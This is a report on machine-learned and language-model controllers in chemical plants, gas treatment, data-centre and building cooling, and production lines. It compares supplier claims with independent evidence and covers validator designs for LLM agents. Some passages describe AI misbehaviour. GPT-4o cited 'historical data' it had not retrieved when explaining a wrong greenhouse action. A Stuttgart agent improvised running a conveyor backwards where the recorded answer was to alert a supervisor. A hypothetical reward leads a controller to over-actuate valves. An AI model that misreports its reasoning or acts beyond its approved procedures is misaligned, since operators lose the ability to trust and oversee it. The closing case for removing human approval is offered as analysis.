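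Yokogawa had tried FKDPP on a control training system in 2019 and on a simulator of an entire plant in 2020. For the column, the two companies built a simulator from plant data, and their engineers retrained the policy whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then took over the valves within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

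The closed-loop test ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports that no operator took over and that all of the product met specification. The controller operated only two valves on one column, though some coverage made the test sound much larger. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' journal, JPT, ran the headline *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days*. The test also took place entirely in winter and was too short to reveal much about rare failures.

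After a planned maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the same policy stayed in use after the plant was modified. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023.

The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. A footnote in the announcement says the figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Yokogawa does not give that steam's share of the column's total, but if it were a quarter, the column would have used 10% less steam overall. The comparison does not show how a newly designed MPC would have performed on the same two valves.

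By 2026, the controller had been in service for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, and Sakura said it had had no model-related problems. He said this at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. His statement does not cover how often operators switched the controller off for other reasons. Even so, four years of use is more persuasive than the steam figure, because ENEOS pays for the steam and for any bad product, and so had good reason to stop using a controller that performed poorly.

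The operators kept most of their work. The controller took over part of one of the six jobs in a remote operations centre, choosing how to adjust the process. People still judged alarms, stopped the process and sent others to look. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* that operators previously had to intervene around the clock and afterwards "did not need to do anything", but this can only refer to the controller's tasks. He said he had no accurate figures, but guessed that customers would say 50–70% of their control points run without manual intervention. If he is right, many other manual tasks could be candidates for learned control.

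Yokogawa is now selling learned controllers more widely. In November 2026, it announced a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with a function called AI Control.

### Gas treatment at Fadhili

The controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia run a larger process. Raw natural gas can contain hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive, and carbon dioxide. An acid gas removal unit washes the gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb both. Steam then heats the solution to drive off the absorbed gases, and pumps return it for reuse. Circulating less solution saves steam and electricity, but circulating too little leaves hydrogen sulphide in the gas.

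Yokogawa (2025) describes a three-phase rollout, with each phase covering more sections of the unit, until several coordinated FKDPP agents controlled its core process. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that they could rely on its safety functions. Yokogawa does not claim that the agents run the gas plant beyond this unit.

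Yokogawa reports initial savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. It does not say who took the measurements, over what period or against what baseline. The baseline might have been manual operation, PID loops or an older MPC, and the same saving would be much more impressive against a well-maintained MPC than against a neglected one. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa's chief executive described the results as exceeding expectations.

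Yokogawa also reports better stability but does not say how much hydrogen sulphide remained in the treated gas. Without that figure, the savings are hard to judge, just as a steam saving on the distillation column means little without the product's purity. Yokogawa says manual intervention fell significantly, so operators evidently still stepped in.

All the performance figures from Yokkaichi and Fadhili come from the supplier or its customers. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the JSR project, but the subsidy does not confirm the figures. Yokogawa checked its own model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability, and Tanoguchi said that third-party guidelines were needed. Companies have little reason to publicise trials they abandon, so two announced successes cannot show how often such projects work.

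An independent test would be fairly easy to design. A plant could switch between the learned controller and its best conventional one in randomly chosen weeks, while someone outside both companies recorded steam, product quality and every operator intervention. Over enough weeks, variations in weather and feed would affect both controllers about equally.

### Conditions outside training

Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as able to handle new situations "to a certain extent". Engineer Live omits this qualification and writes that the agents can adapt to scenarios not explicitly included in training. Neither gives an example of the agents doing so.

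The qualification matters because the controller estimates the best action from similar past trials, using a kernel to measure similarity. In a familiar state, it has many such trials. In a state far from anything in training, a typical kernel gives every past trial a similarity close to zero. The estimates then contain almost no information about which action is best, but the controller still outputs a valve position.

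The controller's year at Yokkaichi is good evidence that it can cope with changing weather and feed, but weaker evidence that it can cope with a stuck valve or damage inside the column. Engineers can write software that returns the process to conventional control when any reading falls outside the range covered in training. This would miss some cases where each reading is within its range but the combination is new, such as an unusually high feed rate with unusually low steam pressure.

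### Ageing equipment

The behavior of equipment can also diverge from the simulator's so gradually that no single day looks unusual. For example, deposits can build up in a heat exchanger until the same valve opening delivers less heat than it did in training.

The integral term in a PID loop accumulates past error and helps bring the process back to its target. A learned policy that sets valve positions directly may lack an equivalent, and the process could settle slightly off target. Engineers can reduce the problem by including the accumulated error in the policy's inputs, or by having the policy choose setpoints for lower-level PID loops.

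The Yokkaichi policy kept working after maintenance and modifications, which its co-developer Takamitsu Matsubara took as a sign of robustness. The companies have not described the modifications, so it is hard to judge how much they tested the policy. If a policy needs retraining, engineers have to update the simulator first and then test the new policy almost as carefully as the original. Learned control would then need much the same periodic maintenance as MPC.

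### What the reward leaves out

Matsubara calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. A policy that maximizes a poorly designed reward can harm the plant.

Suppose the invented column above runs with a weight of 1, uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour and moves its steam valve about once every 15 minutes, for a reward of −11. Suppose also that the controller could reach the same purity with 9.9 tonnes by reacting to every small fluctuation and moving the valve every minute. The reward would improve to −10.9, so training would favour this behaviour. The valve would move 1,440 times a day instead of 96 and wear out much sooner, but the reward has no term for wear. With a penalty of 0.2 for each movement, training would instead favour moving the valve every 15 minutes, which would give an average reward of about −11.01, compared with −11.1 for moving it every minute.

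Engineers can easily add valve wear to a controller's reward because they know about it. Other omissions are harder to anticipate. A controller that saves steam in one unit may send a less steady flow to the next, leaving another team to deal with it. In an amine unit, a reward based on energy use and gas quality would omit pipe corrosion. Fixed limits help only if someone has thought to measure the quantity the reward leaves out.

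Experienced operators may account for factors that the controller's reward omits, without ever having written them down, and their objections are one of the few ways to discover those omissions. At Yokkaichi, operators spent six months deciding which recommendations to enter. A company that repeats this process should record every recommendation its operators refuse, and why, before it lets the controller move the valves.

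## Heating and cooling of offices and data centres

A building management system (BMS) controls the heating, cooling and ventilation of a large building. In a typical office block, it runs chillers, which cool water, and pumps, which send the water around the building. Fans blow air over pipes of chilled water and into the rooms. Dampers, movable flaps in the ducts, control how much air each area gets and how much comes from outdoors. The chillers move the building's heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers remove that heat by evaporation.

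Many combinations of settings can produce the same cooling. If the cooling towers run harder, for example, the chillers need less electricity, and the best balance depends on the weather and on how much heat the building produces. Most plants use fixed rules, called the sequence of operations, that set when each machine starts and what its setpoint is. Engineers who adjust these rules often look after several buildings remotely.

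Buildings were among the first places where machines took over this supervisory work, partly because buildings warm up and cool down slowly. A controller can therefore spend a minute calculating each adjustment, and people usually have time to correct a bad one. Large buildings also already have plenty of sensors. A mistake in an office usually wastes electricity or makes people uncomfortable, whereas one in the Fadhili gas plant could leave poisonous hydrogen sulphide in the gas.

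Mistakes can be much more serious in some buildings. A hospital keeps the air pressure in an isolation room below that of the corridor so that germs do not drift out, and a laboratory relies on fans to remove toxic fumes. Slowing the wrong fan to save energy could endanger people in either place.

Server halls can overheat quickly if cooling stops. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a data centre whose service agreement requires the air entering the servers to stay between 18°C and 27°C. It also reports that nearly 20% of high-impact data-centre outages cost more than $1 million. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that learning by trial and error in a working hall could overheat the servers and shut them down.

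### Google's data centres

The best-known early use of machine learning in cooling was in Google's data centres. Google owned the buildings, the servers and the records, and the data centres' demand for cooling was steadier than an office's.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a data centre cooling system that only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

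The 40% saving applied only to cooling energy. It reduced the PUE overhead by 15%, where overhead means all the energy that does not go to the computers. At a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower total energy use by about 1.6%. The announcement illustrated the result with a graph of one typical day, on which the recommendations were switched on and then off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

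Google's operators said that carrying out the AI system's recommendations took too much effort, so DeepMind built a version that controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read the sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded those it was not confident about. It checked the best remaining actions against limits set by the operators. The control system at the data centre then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

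If the software broke a limit, the plant moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the old rules at any time. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", but Gamble and Gao say operators still supervised it.

The improvement over past performance grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. DeepMind had restricted the software to a narrower range of settings than before, giving up some savings for safety. Because the comparison was with past performance, the software's contribution is hard to separate from that of other changes at the data centres.

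It is also unclear whether the software used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. The software resembled model predictive control (MPC), but it learned its model from data.

### Alternate days at two sites

DeepMind and Google tested a similar system in other companies' buildings with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports two trials of about three months each, one at a university where a single chiller plant cooled several buildings, and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

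The learned controller and the existing rules ran each plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and demand. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's choices could still affect the results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. These results are better evidence than the savings reported from Yokkaichi and Fadhili because the comparison ran alongside the trial. Engineers had also improved the existing rules, which made them harder to beat.

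The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the machines ran near capacity and there were fewer choices to make. A building in a hot climate might therefore save less over a full year. Luo and colleagues report that comfort was unchanged, but they judged this by the building managers' limits, not by asking the occupants.

### One control step

Every five minutes, the controller received 50 measurements, which engineers had selected from 176. It then generated about 100,000 candidate actions. Each was a combination of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, and had to satisfy 59 limits on those settings.

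Ten neural networks, trained from different random starting points, predicted what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. Their average prediction is μ, and σ measures how much they disagree. The controller treated disagreement as a reason for caution:

- keep an action only if μ + σ for each limited quantity, such as a water temperature, is within its limit
- from those left, choose the action with the lowest μ + σ for power

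Suppose the chilled water must not rise above 7.0°C. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate | Highest water temperature (μ + σ) | Average power (μ + σ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the current settings | 6.2 + 0.1 = 6.3°C | 310 + 4 = 314 kW | Allowed |
| B: make the chilled water slightly warmer | 6.7 + 0.1 = 6.8°C | 298 + 5 = 303 kW | **Chosen** |
| C: make it warmer still | 6.9 + 0.3 = 7.2°C | 285 + 8 = 293 kW | Rejected |
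| D: run the cooling towers much harder | 6.3 + 0.2 = 6.5°C | 290 + 20 = 310 kW | Allowed |

Candidate C has the lowest predicted power, but its predicted temperature is only just within the limit. Candidate D might save more than B, but the networks' predictions for it diverge. In 5% of steps, the controller explored by subtracting σ from the predicted power instead of adding it, which favoured uncertain options. Candidate D would then score best, at 270 kW, and trying it would show whether the prediction was right. The controller retrained on the new data every day.

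The chosen setpoints went to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could change the setpoints. Ordinary control loops then adjusted the equipment to reach them.

The existing rules took over again if no candidate passed the filter or if the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Luo and colleagues or Trane could also switch the controller off, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The site needs a similar rule for lost connections, such as returning the building management system to its existing rules after ten minutes without new setpoints.

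The old rules were a dependable fallback during these trials because they had run the plant the day before. After several years of learned control, they might no longer suit the building, and nobody would have tested them recently.

### Practical problems

The researchers had less than a year of past data from the existing rules, which had chosen much the same settings throughout. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and to ignore the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted effect made sense. Giving the networks fewer inputs helped, as did training them only on data from days when the learned controller was running, even though the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

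Writing down the limits was also difficult. Building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. By comparing the two controllers' decisions, the team found that other limits blocked actions the old rule-based controller took routinely.

Engineers wrote rules for choosing how many chillers to run, rather than having the controller learn to make that decision. Chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the choice required looking much further ahead than 15 minutes.

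Some sensors gave impossible readings or got stuck on one value, and others used different units from the limits. The team worked faster at the second site because it had a checklist by then, but it concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked without major changes.

### Field results since 2022

Most machine-learned building controllers have run only in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of the reinforcement learning studies tested a controller in a real building.

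In one of the few direct comparisons with MPC, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller and MPC for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). Compared with a constant thermostat setting, the learned controller saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy and MPC saved 18.1%. The 95% confidence intervals were 2.6–38.3% and 4.4–30.9%, so the test cannot show which saved more energy. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

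The learned controller did take less work to set up than MPC. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would need about six days for the learned controller and nine for MPC, including four days for each to install and test equipment. They also cite a trial in a commercial test building where failures often came from communication errors between computers rather than from the control algorithms.

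For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 report of 14–21% savings from a learned controller in a working facility. Other results that sound like field trials come from simulations. Zhang and colleagues measured a saving of up to 4.09% in a simulator calibrated to a real data centre, although they describe their case studies as "on a real-world data center cooling system". The simulator's average error in total cooling power was 1.86%, which is large relative to a saving of about 4%.

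Operators also seem to have become more sceptical. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions in data centres fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

The evidence is even thinner for language-model agents, which use a large language model to read information and propose actions. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and judged none ready for routine use. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. One study of a hospital's chillers was presented as a field study, but its system had been tested in a simulator.

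The main real-world test took place in an office in Yokohama with about 19 people. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) gave a language model sensor readings, a map of the room and comments from the occupants. The model suggested temperature settings, which the occupants could apply at the thermostats. Energy use fell by up to 47.92%, but according to Neubauer and colleagues, the two test periods covered only about seven and a half weeks.

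GPT-4's mistakes in an earlier trial of the prompt are a reason to keep people involved. The researchers asked it to cool four imaginary rooms to 22°C, and it chose stronger cooling for a room at 19°C than for one at 23°C. Only about 30% of its answers put the rooms in a consistent order.

Offices can save a lot of energy without a learned controller. *A longitudinal field study of sensor-driven occupancy-centric HVAC controls* describes an office in the southern United States where sensors counted people and control sequences adjusted temperature and ventilation to match. Over 13 months, energy use fell by 43% on workdays and 55% on weekends and holidays. The offices and baselines differed too much to rank the results, but a company considering a learned controller should first check how much it could save by not cooling empty rooms.

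### Months of waste without an alarm

A building can waste energy for months while its rooms stay comfortable and no alarm goes off. Alarms usually go off when a reading passes a set limit, and few buildings have a limit for wasted energy. A plant that should average 300 kW but uses 10% more wastes about 130,000 kWh in six months.

Sensor drift, a gradual error in a reading that still looks plausible, is one reason a controller may make the water the wrong temperature. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller sensor that read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F at the main sensor. This worked because the limit applied to the main sensor's reading. If that sensor had read 2°F too high, the controller would have made the water colder than necessary while the screens showed the right temperature.

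As deposits build up in a chiller, daily retraining can hide the extra energy use, because the networks learn how much power a dirty chiller needs and their predictions stay accurate. Alternating with the old rules would not reveal the increase either, since both controllers run the same chiller.

A learned controller may also be off. If it hands control back to the old rules and nobody switches it on again, the building keeps working but the savings disappear, so someone needs to check regularly which controller is running.

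Engineers can find most of these problems by tracking the electricity used per unit of cooling and comparing it with earlier periods of similar weather and load. They can detect a dirty chiller by comparing its current figure with that from the weeks just after its last cleaning. They can find sensor drift by comparing sensors that should agree. When only one chiller is running, for example, the water leaving it should be at almost the same temperature as the water in the main pipe.

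Software can run many of these checks every day. Foobot, which sells building control software, describes combining standard health checks with alerts designed for each building. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends cautiously estimating what a plant would have used under different settings and checking that the results are physically plausible.

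Occupants can report discomfort, as they did in the Indiana house, but they rarely notice wasted energy. They may open a window or bring in a heater instead of complaining, which adds to the waste and makes the cause harder to find. A building's managers could run the old rules for a few days every month, in varied weather, to see whether the learned controller still saves energy. This would also test the old rules as a fallback before anyone needed them.

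## Language-model agents as plant supervisors

The learned controllers in chemical plants and cooling systems choose settings for working equipment. When a pump fails or a valve sticks, control usually returns to fixed rules or to an operator. The operator then has to read the alarms, compare them with drawings and written procedures, and plan a way back to safe operation. Researchers have been testing language-model agents on these tasks.

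Fixed logic handles the faults that engineers anticipated, but engineers cannot write a response for every combination of faults. If ten pieces of equipment can each be healthy, weak or failed, there are 59,049 combinations. Most need no special response, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones do. A reinforcement learning controller could train on simulated faults, but engineers would have to design a reward that made sense in all of them.

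A language model can read procedures, equipment lists and alarm messages, and has general knowledge about pumps and valves from its training. Xia's doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), argues that language models suit rare and varied situations. Xia considers ordinary PLC programs more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive work.

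Language models also make mistakes that a PLC program would not. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may invent component names, propose impossible actions or ignore equipment limits. They consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers.

### A greenhouse without a validator

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to directly control the heater and fan of an acrylic greenhouse about half a metre wide, with a live plant inside. The model received the target temperature and the temperatures inside and outside, and returned a heater setting, a fan setting and a short reason.

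Even with no other information, GPT-4o followed the target reasonably well. The researchers could also change its objective by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. When they asked it to use the fan as little as possible, fan use fell, but some versions of the controller then struggled to cool the greenhouse.

One version of the agent could look up earlier experiments in a database. Once, when the greenhouse was at 28.4°C and the target was 31°C, the lookup failed. GPT-4o set the heater to 75% and switched on the fan, which worked against the heater because the outside air was at 22.6°C. It cited "historical data" in its explanation, although it had retrieved no temperature records. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the failure is easy to see in the log, but someone would have to check. A rule that blocked the fan whenever the greenhouse was too cold would have stopped the action without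 anyone reading the explanation.

### Propose, validate and act

A validator is a separate program that checks a proposed action against rules or a simulation before any equipment moves. Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have built a recovery system around one. Suppose deposits build up on the cooling surfaces of a chemical reactor, and the reactor starts to overheat. The system responds in five steps:

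1. Monitoring software detects the fault by comparing readings with statistics from normal operation.
2. A database lookup finds the equipment involved, its limits and its interlocks.
3. The language model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as a lower setpoint for the feed rate.
4. The validator checks the proposal.
5. If the proposal passes, the new setpoint goes to the ordinary PID loops, which move the valves.

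Only the third step needs a language model. In simplified notation, the tutorial describes the process as:

a ~ π(x, f, k, h)

apply a only if V(x, a, k, M) = accept

Here x is the state of the plant, f is the fault, k is the knowledge from the database, and h is the list of reasons for earlier rejections. The symbol ~ means that the language model π draws its proposal a from a range of possible answers, so the same inputs can lead to different proposals. V is the validator and M is its own model of the plant. V does not receive the language model's explanation, so a persuasive explanation cannot help a bad action pass validation.

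A rule-based validator checks whether the equipment named in a proposed action exists, whether the values are within limits and whether the plant's logic permits the action. These checks take almost no time, but they cannot predict how the process will respond. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a digital twin (a software model that receives data from the plant) and calculates what the action would do.

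The water tank from the start of the report illustrates the difference. Suppose its running pump has weakened and can deliver only 50 litres a minute, the standby pump is away for repair, and the plant is drawing 60 litres a minute (the figures are invented).

| Proposal | Rule check | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start pump 3 | Rejected: the tank has two pumps | Not run |
| Raise the level setpoint to 3.2 m | Rejected: the limit is 2.8 m | Not run |
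| Keep the setpoint at 2 m | Passed | Rejected: the level keeps falling |
| Limit the plant's draw to 45 litres a minute | Passed | **Accepted: the level recovers** |

Building the database is the largest cost of deploying such a system, according to the tutorial. Engineers have to collect drawings, interlock lists and operating limits for each plant, and people still have to review any safety-critical information that software extracts. The language model also needs maintenance, because a supplier can change a cloud model without notice. Vyas and colleagues recommend using a fixed model version and replaying recorded faults after every update.

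### Rejections and timeouts

When the validator rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, which goes into the next prompt. A specific reason works better than a bare rejection. For the tank, the reason might be that the level would drop below one metre in 12 minutes with the pump already at full speed.

The system allows a limited number of attempts within a limited time. If none succeeds, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed in advance. The fallback, like any safe state, has to suit the process. The time limit has to run on a clock outside the language model, because a lost connection to a cloud service could otherwise leave the plant waiting for an answer. The safety instrumented system stays active throughout.

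Extra attempts give the model more chances to find a good action, but they also increase the risk that the validator accepts a bad one. If the validator wrongly accepts one bad proposal in 20, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one in up to five consecutive bad proposals is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

### When the validator's model is wrong

An inaccurate simulation can accept a bad proposal or reject a good one. If it assumes the weakened pump can deliver 70 litres a minute when it can really deliver only 50, it will accept the proposal to keep the setpoint at two metres, and the real tank will run low. If it assumes 40, it will reject the limit of 45 litres a minute, which would have worked, and the plant may go to its fallback unnecessarily.

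Unfamiliar faults are a deeper problem. The validator can only simulate faults that somebody has already modelled, as the Imperial and Hamburg researchers acknowledge. But the main reason to use a language model is to handle faults that nobody anticipated, and the validator offers the least protection when those occur.

Engineers can reduce the risk by accepting an action only if it works across a range of assumptions, such as a pump delivering anywhere from 40 to 60 litres a minute. They can also continuously compare the real process with the simulation's forecast once the action starts. If the tank level departs from the forecast, the system can stop the change and switch to its fallback.

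### Fault recovery in two simulated plants

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested this design on two simulated processes. The first was a mixing plant that fills three tanks in sequence and empties them into a fourth, with a main pump and a bypass pump. The agents chose the plant's next operating state and which pumps and valves to switch on. The second was a stirred reactor with PID loops for feed, level and temperature, for which the agents chose new setpoints.

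The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. A run counted as a success only if the validator accepted one of the model's proposals within the allowed number of attempts. Runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures, even if the plant could keep operating.

| Process | Fault | Successes, GPT-4.1-mini | Successes, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Failed pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
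| Mixing | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Mixing | Clogging | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing | Faulty sensor | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Mixing | Leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surfaces | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10/10 | 4/10 |

GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 50 mixing runs and 28 of 30 reactor runs, while GPT-4o-mini recovered in 41 of the mixing runs and 23 of the reactor runs. For the mixing plant, the paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 for GPT-4.1-mini and 51 out of 60 for GPT-4o-mini, but each total probably includes ten runs without a fault.

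GPT-4o-mini performed poorly in two of the mixing scenarios. When the main pump was weakened, it switched on everything it needed but often switched on the main pump too. When a sensor was faulty, it chose the bypass even though the normal route was still usable. It never left out a pump or valve that the plan required, so a stricter list of permitted equipment would have prevented many of its errors.

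Vyas and colleagues do not report what share of proposals the validator rejected, but their figures for runs that recovered after a rejection imply that GPT-4o-mini had at least one proposal rejected in about 45 of the 50 mixing runs, and that about 36 of those runs still succeeded. GPT-4.1-mini needed no corrections in the mixing runs but averaged about two extra attempts when the reactor's cooling valve stuck. With that fault, no GPT-4o-mini run recovered after a rejection. Feedback evidently helps with some errors, but a model can also keep proposing variations on the same bad idea.

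The case of the reactor's fouled cooling surfaces best illustrates the judgement that the researchers hope to delegate. The cooling valve was already close to fully open, so asking for a lower temperature would have achieved nothing. Reducing the feed succeeded because it produced less heat, though it also produced less product.

The test conditions were easier than those in a real plant. The plants were simulated, so the experiments did not test what happens when a validator's model differs from the equipment. Separate monitoring software identified the fault, so the agents did not have to diagnose it. In the mixing plant, the database also listed the correct pumps and valves for each operating state, so the agents could look up part of the answer. A rule-based program might have done equally well, but the paper compares the two language models only with each other. Newer models would probably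 make fewer mistakes, but they would not remove these limitations. The supplier ABB helped fund the Imperial laboratory.

### Seconds and time constants

A single call to GPT-4.1-mini took a little over two seconds. The average run took 33 seconds in the mixing plant and 52 seconds in the reactor, because the system also had to search the database, run the simulation and sometimes try again.

How much this delay matters depends on the time constant of the process, the time it takes to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden change. For a simple process with time constant τ, the share of the change completed after t seconds is:

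1 − e^(−t/τ)

The time constants below are rough illustrations, since real ones vary widely with the size and design of the equipment.

| Process | Time constant | Change completed in 2.5 s | Change completed in 52 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid flow in a pipe | 3 seconds | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| Gas pressure in a small vessel | 30 seconds | 8% | 82% |
| Temperature in a stirred reactor | 20 minutes | 0.2% | 4% |
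| Air temperature in a large building | 3 hours | 0.02% | 0.5% |

A language model is therefore too slow to hold a flow or a gas pressure steady, but could choose temperature setpoints for a reactor or a building. The tutorial similarly concludes that cloud models suit batch processes and slow supervisory work, where a decision can take tens of seconds. PID loops still handle faster control. A language model would have been fast enough to assess a suspected vapour pocket within Enbridge's ten-minute limit, which allowed time for 11 cycles of 52 seconds.

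The formula can also make a delay look safer than it is. In some reactors, a rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, so the temperature rises faster and faster instead of levelling off. An agent might have time to respond to a slowly fouling cooler, but an emergency shutdown should not have to wait for the agent.

### A production line in Stuttgart

Work on physical equipment has gone further in manufacturing than in chemical processing, at least in the laboratory. Xia, Jazdi and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart built agents for a production line with conveyors, a robot arm and a storage station (*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, 2024).

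Software turns the line's sensor signals into short, timed messages, such as a report that a carrier has reached a conveyor. A manager agent divides a user's request into tasks. Operator agents, each responsible for one part of the line, read the messages and issue commands, such as running a conveyor forwards for 13 seconds. An engineer can change how the line responds to an event by editing a plain-language procedure instead of reprogramming the controller.

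To test the agents, the researchers ran the line by hand and recorded what happened and which commands the operator gave. They turned the records into 100 test cases, in which a language model had to produce the same command as the operator. GPT-4o matched all 68 routine commands but only 13 of the 32 for unexpected events. The unexpected events were supposed to justify using a language model, since a conventional program could also handle the routine ones.

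Matching a recorded command is a strict test, since another response might also be acceptable. In Xia's example, a conveyor fails to move forwards. The correct answer was to alert a supervisor, but the agent tried running the conveyor backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. This might have freed a trapped part or damaged it, and an engineer would probably prefer to decide in advance whether the agent may try it.

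After further training on the recorded cases, GPT-4o matched all 100. The researchers seem to have tested it on the same cases they trained it on, so the perfect score shows that it could learn the line's commands, but not that it could handle a new fault.

An earlier Stuttgart experiment tested plans on the line itself, with people monitoring the equipment throughout. Users gave the agents 50 different tasks, and 88% of the resulting sequences ran successfully and achieved their goal. Xia and colleagues conclude that a system with less than 100% accuracy is not reliable enough to control the line directly, but could suggest actions for a supervisor to approve.

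### What companies use in late 2026

Most industrial agents are still prototypes. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* reviewed 88 publications that described a working application or case study. It rated 14 at the research stage, 66 at the laboratory testing and demonstration stage, and eight at or near operational use.

The review does not count how many systems ran on real equipment. The nearest available figure, eight, is imperfect because some mature systems may manage computer networks or design work, while a laboratory prototype can move real conveyors, as in Stuttgart. The literature search dates from September 2025, so it misses a year of rapid development.

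Helping users was a purpose of 71 of the 88 systems, and control was a purpose of 23. TechTarget, a technology trade publisher, similarly describes agents that check stock, find the right technician and pass on work orders. An agent might detect that a pump needs attention, confirm that a spare bearing is available and recommend a repair time. A mistake could still send a technician to the wrong pump, but a person has a chance to catch the error before anyone takes the pump apart.

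The German industrial group Siemens and the chip-maker Nvidia have shown an AI planner for scheduling production at a working electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, according to the Russian radio column *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision rests with a person") (Леви, 2026). When an order arrives, the planner suggests ways to fulfil it. A digital copy of the factory then shows how each plan would affect the workload and other orders, and a person chooses one.

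The Erlangen system has the same propose-and-validate structure as the Imperial and Hamburg design, with human approval added at the end. The column does not make clear whether the planner uses a language model. A bad plan could delay orders or leave machines idle, but it would not open a valve or override a machine's safety controls.

The plant also uses AI for quality inspection. Before a new circuit board exists, software uses its digital design to generate thousands of images of it, some with defects, and engineers train the inspection system on them. Siemens claims that this cuts engineering work by up to 85% and time to market by up to 40%. The second figure applies only to preparing new products, not to the factory's speed, and neither figure measures how well AI can run a factory.

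Language models that directly control production equipment remain hard to find outside laboratories. Siemens and Nvidia describe a fully autonomous factory as a goal, and neither the Erlangen column nor TechTarget describes an industrial plant where a language model moves equipment without human approval. The greenhouse and the Stuttgart line show that direct control is possible, but both were small and closely watched.

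### How much authority to give an agent

Suppliers expect agents to take on more of the work. IFS, which sells software for managing industrial equipment and field repairs, bought the agent developer TheLoops in 2025. The two companies call their agents "digital co-workers". TechTarget reports that suppliers are moving from assistants that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks across several business systems.

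There is a reasonable case for extending this to equipment. Waiting for approval takes time, and an engineer in a remote operations centre may handle several sites at once. If engineers have accepted hundreds of proposals to make the same small, reversible change, approving the next one may add little. The Imperial and Hamburg design already omits the approval step and carries out any action the validator accepts.

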